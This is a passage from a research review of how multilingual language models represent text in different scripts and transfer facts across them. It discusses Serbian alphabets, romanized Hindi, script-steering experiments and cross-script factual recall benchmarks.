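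Averaged over all models and layers, the two spellings of a sentence had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets. The similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase in the other alphabet was 0.47. This helps to rule out memorisation, because the training data may include some Serbian texts in both alphabets but is unlikely to include a sentence in one alphabet next to its paraphrase in the other.

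The results changed considerably with model size. In the table, the figures for paraphrases and unrelated sentences are averages over the two alphabets.

| Parameters | Same sentence, other alphabet | Paraphrase, same alphabet | Unrelated sentence, other alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
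| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The improvement is larger than the rise from 0.50 to 0.65. In the smallest model, unrelated sentences already had a similarity of 0.42, so having the same meaning added only 0.08. In the largest model, it added 0.44. Karne concludes that changing the alphabet alters the active features less than changing the wording. This is true of the three larger models, but in the smallest, changing the alphabet made more difference.

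The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which is the same in both alphabets, so the comparison is probably made at one of the few tokens the two versions share. The shared full stop can't explain the result, though, because unrelated sentences also end in full stops and overlapped much less.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a larger follow-up, used 300 professionally translated sentences, added Russian, and examined every layer of the largest Gemma 3. The two spellings of a Serbian sentence had a similarity of 0.73. The similarity was 0.63 between an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 between unrelated sentences. Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic, reached only 0.50. The model represented Cyrillic Serbian as much more similar to Serbian in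 Latin letters than to Russian, even though Cyrillic Serbian shares tokens with Russian. If shared tokens determined which texts a finished model represents alike, Cyrillic Serbian should have been closer to Russian.

The absolute figures depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. The follow-up used a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features, so its figure of 0.73 does not mean the overlap grew since the earlier study. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of autoencoder, the two spellings had a similarity of 0.48, but the general pattern was the same. The Gemma tokenizer cuts Cyrillic into about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, but differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences.

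### Hindi in Devanagari and Latin letters

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language-associated units respond to a language itself or to how it is written. These units are active mainly in one language or a few. A unit can be a single neuron (one of the numbers a layer computes in producing its correction) or a sparse autoencoder feature. Earlier work had shown that changing such units can make a model switch languages.

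To find these units, they measured how often each one was active on the tokens of every language. They divided these frequencies by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k),

where p(k) is the share belonging to language k. A neuron active only in Hindi has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active in ten languages has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. The researchers set aside neurons that were seldom active in any language and kept the 1% of the rest with the lowest entropy.

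The researchers selected units twice, once using ordinary text and once using text that a program had romanized. If the units stood for Hindi as a language, both selections should contain the same ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the Jaccard similarity between the two lists was typically below 0.3 for languages with non-Latin scripts. Removing the accent marks from the romanized text also changed most of the list. The overlap between the units for romanized text and those for English was near zero. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect than changing the script, and left an overlap of about 0.6.

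The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces, and that script is a major barrier to a single representation shared by all languages. They suggest this could be why changing the language or script of a request sometimes changes a model's safety behaviour, though they did not test safety behaviour.

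### How both results can be true

Suppose a Serbian sentence in Latin letters activates 20 features. Fifteen concern its content, and five respond to Serbian in Latin script. The Cyrillic version activates the same fifteen content features and five others that respond to Serbian in Cyrillic. Karne counts all the active features, so the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. For the same model and sentence, Verma and colleagues would count only the features that favour a language, and get 0/10.

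The selection rules give reason to take this possibility seriously. To qualify as language-associated, an autoencoder feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature for water would fail this test because most sentences don't involve water. If it responds to water in every language, its entropy is also too high. The same is true of features for danger, cruelty or dishonesty. The method therefore removes almost everything that could represent a particular value before it measures the overlap. The remaining features mostly respond to scripts, common word endings and other constant properties of a language's text.

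A unit can also leave the list while remaining active. If romanization makes a Hindi neuron slightly more active in Spanish too, its entropy rises and it may no longer be among the lowest 1%. The low overlap shows that different units best distinguish Hindi in each script, but the units selected for Devanagari may still be active when the model reads romanized Hindi.

The studies also examined different parts of the model. Karne used the whole vector passed from one layer to the next, while Verma and colleagues looked inside the sublayers that compute corrections to it. Separate neurons could process the spelling in each script and still add nearly the same meaning to the vector. Karne's results come mainly from Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, whereas Verma and colleagues used Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion. Size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because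 Karne found clear overlap at 4 billion parameters.

The quality of the romanized text is a more serious difference. Serbs use both of their alphabets, but Verma and colleagues romanized Hindi with a general-purpose program. It writes पानी as *pānī*, where most people would type *pani*. Karne objects that models rarely encounter such text, so the experiment changes how natural the text is as well as its script.

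Translation tests partly support this objection. Verma and colleagues had the models translate into English and scored the results by their similarity to a reference translation. Llama-3.2-1B, which supplied most of their main results, scored 0.58 when the Hindi was in Devanagari and 0.14 when it was in Latin letters, so it barely understood the romanized version. Llama-3-8B scored 0.72 and 0.42. For Russian, the larger model did almost as well with romanized text (0.67) as with Cyrillic (0.75), yet the overlap between scripts remained low. Verma and colleagues take this as proof that poor comprehension isn't the cause. But the typical overlap more than doubled, from about 0.11 in the smaller model to 0.25 in the larger one, which understood the text better. Unfamiliar text probably accounts for some of the separation, but not all.

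Romanization doesn't appear to destroy much information that a model needs. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) describes encoders trained from the start on romanized text in a single language. For Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese, they performed about as well as encoders trained on the original script. Over six languages, the average drop in performance was 1.3% with one romanization program and 0.5% with another.

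Swapping the methods between the two languages would settle most of this. Researchers could look for language-associated units in Serbian, and count all active features in Hindi sentences that people had romanized themselves. I expect the lists of units for the two Serbian alphabets to differ a good deal, even though people naturally write Serbian in both, because features that detect a script should by definition differ between scripts.

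Verma and colleagues' interventions also suggest that neurons tied to one script help determine which language and script the model writes in. When they replaced the activity of neurons selected only for Devanagari with its average level in English text, Llama-3.2-1B often switched from Hindi to fluent English. Doing the same to neurons selected for both scripts had little effect in that model but a larger one in Gemma-2-2B.

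### How a model selects a script

Even if meaning is largely shared between scripts, the model still has to answer in the right one. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to languages with non-Latin scripts. They found that words often appeared in Latin letters in the intermediate layers before the model produced them in their own script, which they called latent romanization. They also moved activations between prompts and concluded that models encode concepts similarly whether or not the text is romanized.

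In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) extended this to transliteration, converting a word from one script to another. They asked Llama-2-13B to write the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, in Devanagari. Neither script is Latin, but in the middle and upper layers the logit lens showed the pieces *ka*, *adu* and *va* before Devanagari characters replaced them. Romanized pieces also appeared in four newer models, and with Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek as the target script.

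Like "latent English", this may be a by-product of the training data. A vector that represents the sound of a word might lie closest to Latin tokens only because the model was trained on them most. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the result as a sign of what can be decoded from the layers, and don't claim that the model needs the Latin form to reach its answer.

They then tried to control the script directly. Using 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its usual script and in Latin letters, they calculated the average vector for each script at every layer. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

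v_j = (m_j(Latin) − m_j(native)) / ‖m_j(Latin) − m_j(native)‖,

where m_j is the average at layer j and the division sets the length of the direction to 1. While the model wrote an answer, they added a multiple of v_j to the vector at every layer to push it towards Latin script, or subtracted it to push the other way. With a moderate push, most answers changed script. Asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, Llama-3.1-8B gave sensible advice in Hindi, but in Latin letters.

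A direction averaged from Hindi and Arabic also turned output in Russian, Greek, Thai and other languages into Latin letters in most cases. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in speech recognition models. These models can transcribe spoken Serbian in either Cyrillic or Latin letters, and which one they use can be unstable. The researchers tested whether steering could keep the transcript in one script, and also used it to transcribe languages in scripts they don't normally use, such as Italian in Cyrillic.

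Gurgurov and colleagues tested which attention heads determine the output script. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompt in Latin and Devanagari script. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output in the Latin run with its output from the Devanagari run and measured how much this raised the odds of a Devanagari next token. Most of the model's roughly one thousand heads had almost no effect, but five in the later layers had large effects.

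Replacing the output of these five heads throughout the answer made the model write in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, although the prompts were in Latin letters. Replacing it only for the first token worked on 36% of the prompts, so the heads continue to influence the script after that token. Replacing the output of only three of the five was not enough, and replacing that of five random heads had no effect. When the researchers repeated the search with Arabic, they found many of the same heads. Sets of heads found with Hindi or Arabic could also switch the script in most of the other languages tested, including Russian, Greek and Japanese, when the replacement output came from prompts in those languages. The results were weaker in the largest model, possibly because control of the script is spread over more heads.

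The meaning is not always preserved in the printed examples. Asked in Devanagari for a short story in Marathi, Llama-3.1-8B began a tale about a small bird. With ten heads replaced, it still told a story, now in Latin letters, but the language had shifted from Marathi to Hindi. Even without any intervention, when the request was in romanized Marathi, the model offered something that could be made with only five or six ingredients. The Marathi word for "story", romanized as *gosht*, looks like the Hindi and Urdu word for "meat". The two words are spelled differently in Devanagari, so romanization created a false friend and the model answered the wrong question.

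### Why Latin script behaves differently

Switching from Latin to another script was easier than switching back. Replacing the five heads turned romanized Hindi into Devanagari every time, but turned Devanagari into Latin letters on only 77% of prompts. That fell to 4% when the researchers replaced only the first token's activity. No small group of heads stood out as responsible for Latin output. Individual heads shifted the log-odds by up to about 2 towards Devanagari, but only by about 0.3 towards Latin.

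A likely reason is that Latin script is the default. Most of the text these models learn from is in Latin letters, so many parts of the network make Latin tokens more likely, and no special component has to select them. Writing in Devanagari requires a signal strong enough to override this. Adding that signal to a Latin run is therefore enough to switch the script, whereas removing it from a Devanagari run relies on the rest of the network to produce Latin letters. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the ten most influential heads, 20% of answers to Devanagari prompts came out in Latin script and 80% stayed in Devanagari, so other components must help to maintain the script. No answers to Latin prompts changed to Devanagari.

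The steering results have a similar explanation. Steering a model towards Latin script leaves it only one script to use, but steering it away from Latin leaves many. When steered away, Polish text sometimes switched to Cyrillic script, Indonesian to Thai and French to Arabic.

The way the researchers chose the heads may explain part of the difference between the success rates. They ranked the heads by the sum of their effects in both directions, and the effects towards Devanagari dominated the ranking because they were several times larger. The chosen heads were therefore better suited to producing Devanagari than Latin. The selection doesn't affect the measurements of individual heads, which showed the same asymmetry before any ranking.

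Much of the choice of script happens in late layers, which matters for the transfer of values. If a model decides whether to refuse or what to recommend in earlier layers, it could express the same decision in either alphabet. This is an inference, since none of these experiments looked at refusals or opinions.

### From shared features to transferred values

Two texts can have a high overlap and still not share the features that matter. If each text activates 22 features and their similarity is 0.73, they share about 19 of them. The average doesn't show whether a feature for deception, for example, is one of the 19.

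In a follow-up, Karne selected individual features that were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatic labels described a topic, such as "diseases and conditions". Karne then checked whether these features were also active for the Serbian versions. At layer 16 of the largest Gemma 3 model, they were inactive about 21% of the time in each alphabet. At layer 53 of 62, they were inactive 26% of the time in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic, compared with 7% for English paraphrases.

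The two Serbian versions use the same words, so the gap between 26% and 35% must come from the script. Karne attributes it to the amount of training data. Serbian accounts for less than 0.3% of pages in a large web archive, and a 2016 estimate puts about 70% of Serbian web use in Latin script. A safety monitor that relied on one late-layer feature could therefore work less well in Cyrillic. The comparison with English is harder to interpret, because the selection favoured features that respond to English and Russian. A related feature may also be active when the expected one is not, in which case the model would still represent the topic.

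More generally, overlap is only a correlation. Even if the shared features influence a model's answers, training in one alphabet might change other parts of the model. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested whether bringing representations closer together improves transfer. They used XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters, and four language pairs, including German–English and Korean–Kazakh. Further training pulled the representations of translated sentences together, matched tokens with the words of both sentences, or had the model fill in blanks. The researchers tried every combination of these methods, producing 28 models.

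They then trained each model on English examples of two tasks, labelling parts of speech and sorting sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages. When this training could change the whole model, the earlier alignment made little difference. Average accuracy in sorting by topic was 88% without alignment, and alignment changed it by between −4 and +1 percentage points. For parts of speech, average accuracy was 72% without alignment, and the change was between −3 and +4 points.

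The outcome was different when the researchers froze the model and trained only a final classification layer. Pulling sentences together, with or without the other methods, then raised topic-sorting accuracy by 10 to 15 points from 72%. Part-of-speech tagging benefited most consistently from filling in blanks, which involves no explicit alignment. Alignment can evidently help, but whether it does depends on the task and on whether later training preserves the alignment.

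Veitsman and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients, the directions in which each kind of training pushes the model's parameters. For parts of speech, the gradients of the task and of the alignment training were often close to right angles, so progress on one did little for the other, and sometimes they conflicted. For topic sorting, the gradients pointed in somewhat more similar directions. Training a model to refuse certain requests in English might likewise push its parameters in a direction that has little to do with making its representations of two languages similar.

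The study is weaker evidence against alignment than its title suggests. Many of the language pairs were already very close, with a similarity of about 0.98 for Spanish and English, so most gains in sentence-level similarity were below 0.02. Matching tokens alone often reduced accuracy, but it was also the only method that didn't bring the languages closer in the middle of the model. The experiment used a single small encoder and measured skills rather than values. It does show that researchers have to measure transfer rather than infer it from similarity.

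A test in Serbian would train a new disposition in one alphabet and look for it in the other. Developers could use Serbian examples in Latin letters to teach a Gemma model to recommend repairing broken goods over replacing them, and then ask it for advice in Cyrillic. Reworded questions in Latin letters would be the right comparison, because a model's answers also vary with wording. If the model recommended repairs in 80% of answers to reworded Latin questions and 75% of answers to Cyrillic ones, the change of alphabet would have lowered the rate by five percentage points. Shared tokens could hardly explain the transfer that remained, since Serbian text in the two alphabets has little in common beyond numbers and punctuation.

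The researchers could then test whether shared features caused the transfer by suppressing those that the training had strengthened and that were active in both alphabets. If the preference for repairs disappeared in both, the transfer depended on those features. If it disappeared only in Latin letters, the Cyrillic answers must depend on something else. Suppressing an equal number of random features would show whether the preference had disappeared only because the intervention damaged the model.

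Gurgurov and colleagues steered answers from one script to the other and had another model rate them for relevance and coherence. Those ratings don't show whether an opinion or a refusal stayed the same after the switch. A test that takes less compute could apply the same steering to prompts that call for a judgment, then compare the model's position before and after the script changes. It would test only whether the output script affects a value the model already has, because the prompt stays in its original script and the test involves no training.

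## Facts learned in one script and asked for in another

Facts are easier to track across scripts than a preference for repairing broken goods, because answers to factual questions are either right or wrong. Facts are also the simplest kind of belief that training in one language might pass on to others. If they transfer poorly between scripts, opinions based on them probably do too.

### Questions from one-language articles

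In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that probably appear in a model's training data in only one language, by finding Wikipedia articles that exist in just one of twelve languages. One of their examples is an Indonesian article about the Sarwadharma inscription from eastern Java. A model may be able to date the inscription to 1269 when asked in Indonesian, but not when asked in Chinese or German.

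The researchers sampled 100 articles per language from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and Google's Gemini model wrote a question about each. Annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added context that foreign readers would need, for example changing "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". This left 384 questions, which they translated into the other eleven languages. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web.

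The test gives two scores. Overall success is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the language of the article and in the language of the question. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the article's language that the model also answers correctly in the other language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models in the original study, at 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. It therefore answered about 64% of the questions correctly in the article's language (41.6 / 65.0), and its overall success could not have been higher than that even with perfect transfer.

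Transfer was much better between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian, although only 16 questions were about German facts. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test, but it uses the Latin alphabet and did about as well. Transfer also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

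The test uses Wikipedia as a proxy for a model's training data. But that data may include a fact in the second language from another website, or from an article written after July 2023. Newer models could therefore score higher without being any better at transfer.

### Scores of newer models

Goldman and Shaham report that Gemini 2.5 Pro raised overall success to 52.6% and the transfer score to 77.0%. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including several from 2026, and argue that the transfer score partly measures how reliably a model answers the same question on repeated attempts. If a model answers a question correctly on half its attempts in every language, its accuracy doesn't drop when the language changes, but its transfer score for that question is only 50%.

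They therefore asked each question ten times in each language. If s is the share of correct answers in the original language and t is the average share in the others, they fit the line t = m·s through all the questions, which gives

m = Σ s·t / Σ s².

They call m the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, which is 100% when a model does equally well in every language. The table gives results for some of the models as percentages.

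| Model | Correct in other languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |

On the HAT score, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B transfers facts better than Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus answers more than twice as many questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the transfer score but only 3 points higher on the HAT score. Much of the apparent progress in transfer seems to come from models answering more questions correctly, and more reliably, in the original language.

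Averaged over the models, the HAT score was 79.1% when the two languages shared a script and 61.7% when they didn't. The difference was only half a point in school mathematics, and scores on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects were slightly higher when the scripts differed. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that script matters more in HAT because this factual test requires a model to connect a name in one language with the same name in another, whereas the other two tests mostly need reasoning and general concepts.

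### The script gap in reasoning models

*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports a large script gap even in models that reason before they answer. These models usually write out their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. This should help them work out what an unfamiliar name refers to before they try to recall facts about it. Reasoning does help to some extent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a HAT score of 81.7% with reasoning on and 60.4% with it off.

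They tested five open models: two sizes of Qwen3, GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo-3.1-32B. Besides ECLeKTic, they used MultiLoKo, a set of questions about local matters in 31 languages. Script is tangled up with other differences between languages, so they estimated its effect with a regression,

P(correct) = a + b·R + c·S + d·F + e·L + model + source language.

R is the model's score on a reading test in the language of the question. The test supplies the passages, so the score measures how well the model understands the language rather than which facts it knows. S is 1 if the question is in the same script as the source language and 0 otherwise. F and L are defined the same way for language family and for the language itself. The last two terms account for some models being stronger and some sets of questions being harder.

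Other things being equal, asking in a language that shares the source language's script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language had a statistically significant effect. If a model reads Indonesian and Hindi equally well, it should therefore recall a fact learned in Spanish more reliably when asked in Indonesian than in Hindi, even though Hindi is related to Spanish and Indonesian isn't.

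The size of the gap depends on the controls. In the raw ECLeKTic scores that Bandarkar and colleagues list for three of the models, it was only 6 to 7 points. Obscure names may also be harder to translate between scripts, since many have no settled spelling in the second script. That would make the questions harder to understand, even for someone who knew the answer.

The researchers then tested whether names were the problem by writing the first words of the model's reasoning themselves. One version of this opening included the main name in the question, as written in the source language. The control opening was the same but without the name. Compared with the control, supplying the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the rest.

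This shows that models sometimes have the fact but fail to connect it with the name in the question. This failure explains only part of the gap. Supplying the name reduced the difference between the two groups of questions from 6.6 points to 4.1 for Qwen3-235B, from 5.5 to 4.4 for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 7.5 to 6.5 for GLM-4.5-Air.

Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to teach two models to recover the original name on their own. They had Gemini write questions, along with reasoning about what a strangely spelled name might stand for. One example is a Hungarian question about "Dzeelda", with reasoning that this probably means the video game series *Zelda*. Each model rewrote the reasoning in its own style, so that fine-tuning would teach it to look for the original name rather than to write in an unfamiliar style. GPT-OSS-120B trained on 599 examples and Qwen3-30B on 387.

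Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose only slightly, from 18.1% to 18.9%. It rose 1.2 points for questions in non-Latin scripts and 0.7 points for those in Latin script. Bandarkar and colleagues report that questions that crossed scripts and questions in low-resource languages gained most. They checked only some of the answers in the training examples, because they wanted to teach a way of reasoning rather than facts. The result suggests that post-training can recover some knowledge that a change of script hides, but a few hundred examples recovered little of it.

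### How facts spread during pretraining

A finished model's answers don't show when or how it learned to give a fact in a second language. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, saved at many points during training. They tested each copy in 12 languages on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, and counted how many training documents mentioned both names in each fact (in this example, France and Paris).

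The frequency of facts explained most of what the model knew. By the final checkpoint, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. English accuracy reached about 80% after an eighth of the training steps and hardly improved after that. Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped improving much earlier, while Catalan, French and Spanish kept getting better. This split doesn't follow relatedness to English, since Greek is related but levelled off early, and Turkish kept improving despite being unrelated. Russian and Chinese, which had more text than most of the languages, also kept gaining from transfer, so the amount of text matters too.

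The evidence for transfer comes from questions that the model answered correctly although the facts were rare in the language of the question. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to transfer from English. In languages with non-Latin scripts, the transferred facts were mostly of a few kinds, such as which continent a place is on, which religion a person follows or which company makes a product. In Latin-script languages, they were of more kinds, including people's citizenship. Learning the English name *Bulgaria* helps a model with the similarly spelled Catalan *Bulgària* and Turkish *Bulgaristan*, but not with the Greek or Arabic name.

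Some of this may not be transfer. There are only a few continents and major religions, so a model can often guess them. In Latin-script languages, the correct answer may be the same as the English name, and the document counts can't separate French mentions of *France* and *Paris* from English ones. Liu and colleagues found that rare facts the model got right had representations closer to their English versions than rare facts it got wrong. But the representations of the facts it got wrong also moved closer to English during training, without the answers becoming correct.

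### Removing facts from Persian text

Counting documents can't establish what English contributed, because a model may have learned a fact from a few documents in the second language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore deleted facts from the training data. They took an English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English so that it wouldn't lose what it had learned. Persian uses a form of the Arabic script, so its words share no letters with English.

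The researchers chose 500 facts, such as the city where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model scored five versions of a sentence with different endings, and the researchers took the most probable version as its answer. The wrong endings were plausible. For an Iranian figure's birthplace, for example, they were other large Iranian cities. Random guessing would get 20% right, but the English model got 26.0% in Persian before any Persian training, so 26.0% is the better baseline.

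The table shows percentage accuracy in Persian after training on different versions of the Persian text. The last two columns separate the facts the same model got right in English from those it got wrong.

| Persian training text | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
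| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Subject named only in neutral sentences | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Without random other sentences | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Even with every sentence naming both Einstein and the city deleted, the model could still connect them across neighbouring sentences, so the cleanest test removes every mention of the subject. In that test, accuracy fell to 32.4%. Deleting a similar amount of text at random didn't lower accuracy, so the loss wasn't due to having less text.

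Some transfer remained even without any mention of the subjects in Persian. The model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right, and 24.4% of the others. Some facts are easier to guess in any language, which could explain part of this 15.5-point difference, but the difference was only 3.4 points for the model with no Persian training. The remaining 12 points or so are a rough measure of what English supplied.

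Facts transferred mostly when their subjects were mentioned often in English. Scores were close to the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million mentions, scores were well below the 82% reached by the model trained on the complete Persian text.

Of the facts about internationally known subjects that the model got right in English, it also got 41.5% right in Persian. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, the figure was only 25.0%, or six of 24 facts. Those 24 were 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts tested, which is about what guessing would give. The lower figure therefore does not show that facts about Persian subjects are harder to transfer, because the model knew almost none of them in English.

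The test was also stricter than ordinary training, because the subjects' names had never appeared in the model's Persian training text, so it had to connect an unfamiliar spelling with an English name. But training it on neutral Persian sentences containing the names made the results worse. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repeated sentences gave the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of each name, or that the repetition itself did harm. Either way, exposure to a name's Persian spelling isn't enough to connect it with the facts the model learned in English. The model was also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might connect more of the names.

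### Two names for one person

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the point where such connections fail. They collected 601 pairs of names that belong to the same person, such as a stage name and a birth name, and asked models whether the two names refer to one person. They wrote the names in Devanagari or Latin script and left the question unchanged. For comparison, they paired names of different people with similar backgrounds, such as Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon.

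When asked in Marathi, an Indian language that uses Devanagari, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the non-matching pairs in both scripts. A smaller set of names in Malayalam, which has its own script and belongs to a different language family, gave a similar result: 48.8% in Latin letters and 5.3% in Malayalam script.

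The model nevertheless had much of the information it needed. It answers "yes" when "yes" scores higher than "no". Suppose the "yes" score minus the "no" score is about −1 for matching pairs and −4 for the others. The model has separated the two groups perfectly, but it answers "no" every time. Adding 2 to every difference would correct all the answers.

Something close to this happened in Qwen. In Malayalam script, a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching one about 92.5% of the time, although the model answered "yes" to so few matching pairs. Gopal and colleagues added a single constant, chosen on separate examples, to the Marathi scores in Devanagari, which raised average accuracy over the two kinds of pair from 52.5% to 87.9%. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for Latin names reached 93.3% on Devanagari names, so the activations contained slightly more information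 than the scores did.

Names of the same person often look alike, and a classifier that saw only the spellings at first did as well as one based on the activations. When the researchers chose non-matching names that looked more alike, the spelling classifier fell to 79.6%, while the activation classifier reached 90.8%. The activations must therefore contain some information that the researchers' spelling measures didn't capture, although this may include how familiar a name is.

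To find where the script has its effect, the researchers copied activations from a run with Latin names into a run with Devanagari names. Copying them at the second name, in layers 10 to 18, moved the scores strongly towards "yes", while copying them at the first name did almost nothing. The second name is the earliest point where the model can compare the two. Replacing the activations at both names and the question mark in layers 12 to 17 corrected half of the Marathi errors and 71% of the errors on English questions, but these figures come from only 12 and 24 pairs respectively.

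Devanagari names took about three times as many tokens as Latin ones, but the number of tokens wasn't the main cause. Converting the names automatically into Latin letters cut that number substantially without reliably improving the answers. The usual Latin spelling did improve them, and the automatic conversion produced that spelling for fewer than 5% of names. A name's spelling therefore helps when the model has seen that particular spelling before, and a familiar alphabet alone isn't enough.

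Script affects models in different ways. Gemma-2-2B accepted most pairs, including many that didn't match, so it would tend to treat different people as the same person, whereas Qwen fails to recognise true matches. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a 26-point gap between the scripts in Marathi. Sarvam-M, a related model adapted to Indian languages, had a gap of only 7 points, but it also accepted about a third of the false matches in Devanagari.

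### Which step fails

Suppose someone asks in Hindi for the date of the Sarwadharma inscription, and the model has read about it only in Indonesian. To answer, it has to:

1. recognise the Devanagari tokens as the name of a particular thing;
2. match that name with the one it learned in Latin letters;
3. retrieve the date stored with the Latin name;
4. write the answer in Hindi.

When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original article along with a question in another language, its overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. Much of this increase came from facts the model hadn't known in any language, but the high score shows that the model could read a name in one script, find it in a text written in another, and answer in the language of the question.

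The evidence points most directly to the second step. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 70.0%, and adding the article's title in that language raised it to 75.8%. Bandarkar and colleagues also found that supplying names helped mainly when the question and the fact were in different scripts. In Gopal and colleagues' experiment, the model often had enough information to match two names but didn't use it, so the activations may contain a match that is too weak to affect the answer.

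Recognition and retrieval probably contribute as well. A model's reading ability in the language of the question strongly predicted its accuracy, and most of the script gap remained after Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the original name. A model may retrieve a fact more easily when the whole question resembles the text in which it learned that fact. Shared tokens could help with all of this by linking two spellings, as they did in the small bilingual models of Kallini and colleagues. However, none of these studies separates the effect of shared tokens from that of a shared script.

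### Judgments about people, groups and states

None of these experiments measured opinions, so what follows is inference. A model's judgment of a named person probably also depends on matching names across scripts. If a model learned from English text that a businessman defrauded his customers, it can judge him accordingly in Hindi only if it connects the Devanagari spelling of his name with the same man. A model with Qwen's bias would tend to treat him as a different person, while one with Gemma's might attribute the fraud to someone else with a similar name. The risk of either error is probably greatest for people and small ethnic or political groups whose names appear rarely in English or have several spellings.

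General values may cross scripts more easily. A model doesn't have to match names to disapprove of fraud or refuse to help with it, and in this respect the task is closer to the mathematics questions, where script made almost no difference. English post-training might therefore teach a model to be fair to political parties in every language, yet fail to correct a slant against one party when its name appears in another script. Names can also carry associations separate from any facts about the people who have them, as with the preferences among Chinese names in the next section.

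States and world leaders raise a different problem, because texts in different languages may disagree about them. Models seldom need to match an unfamiliar name here, since their training data covers these subjects in every major language. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two documents about the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When only the non-English document contained the answer, commercial models generally found it whichever language the question was in. When the researchers changed the fact in the English document to contradict the other, the models strongly tended to give the answer from the document in the language of the question.

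These were facts such as dates and numbers, and the documents were in the prompt rather than in the training data. But if models treat what they learned in training the same way, a question about a disputed border could get one answer in English and another in Chinese, even though the model recognises both countries. Matching names better wouldn't fix that, and could make it easier for the more common account in the training data to displace the local one.

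## Simplified and Traditional Chinese

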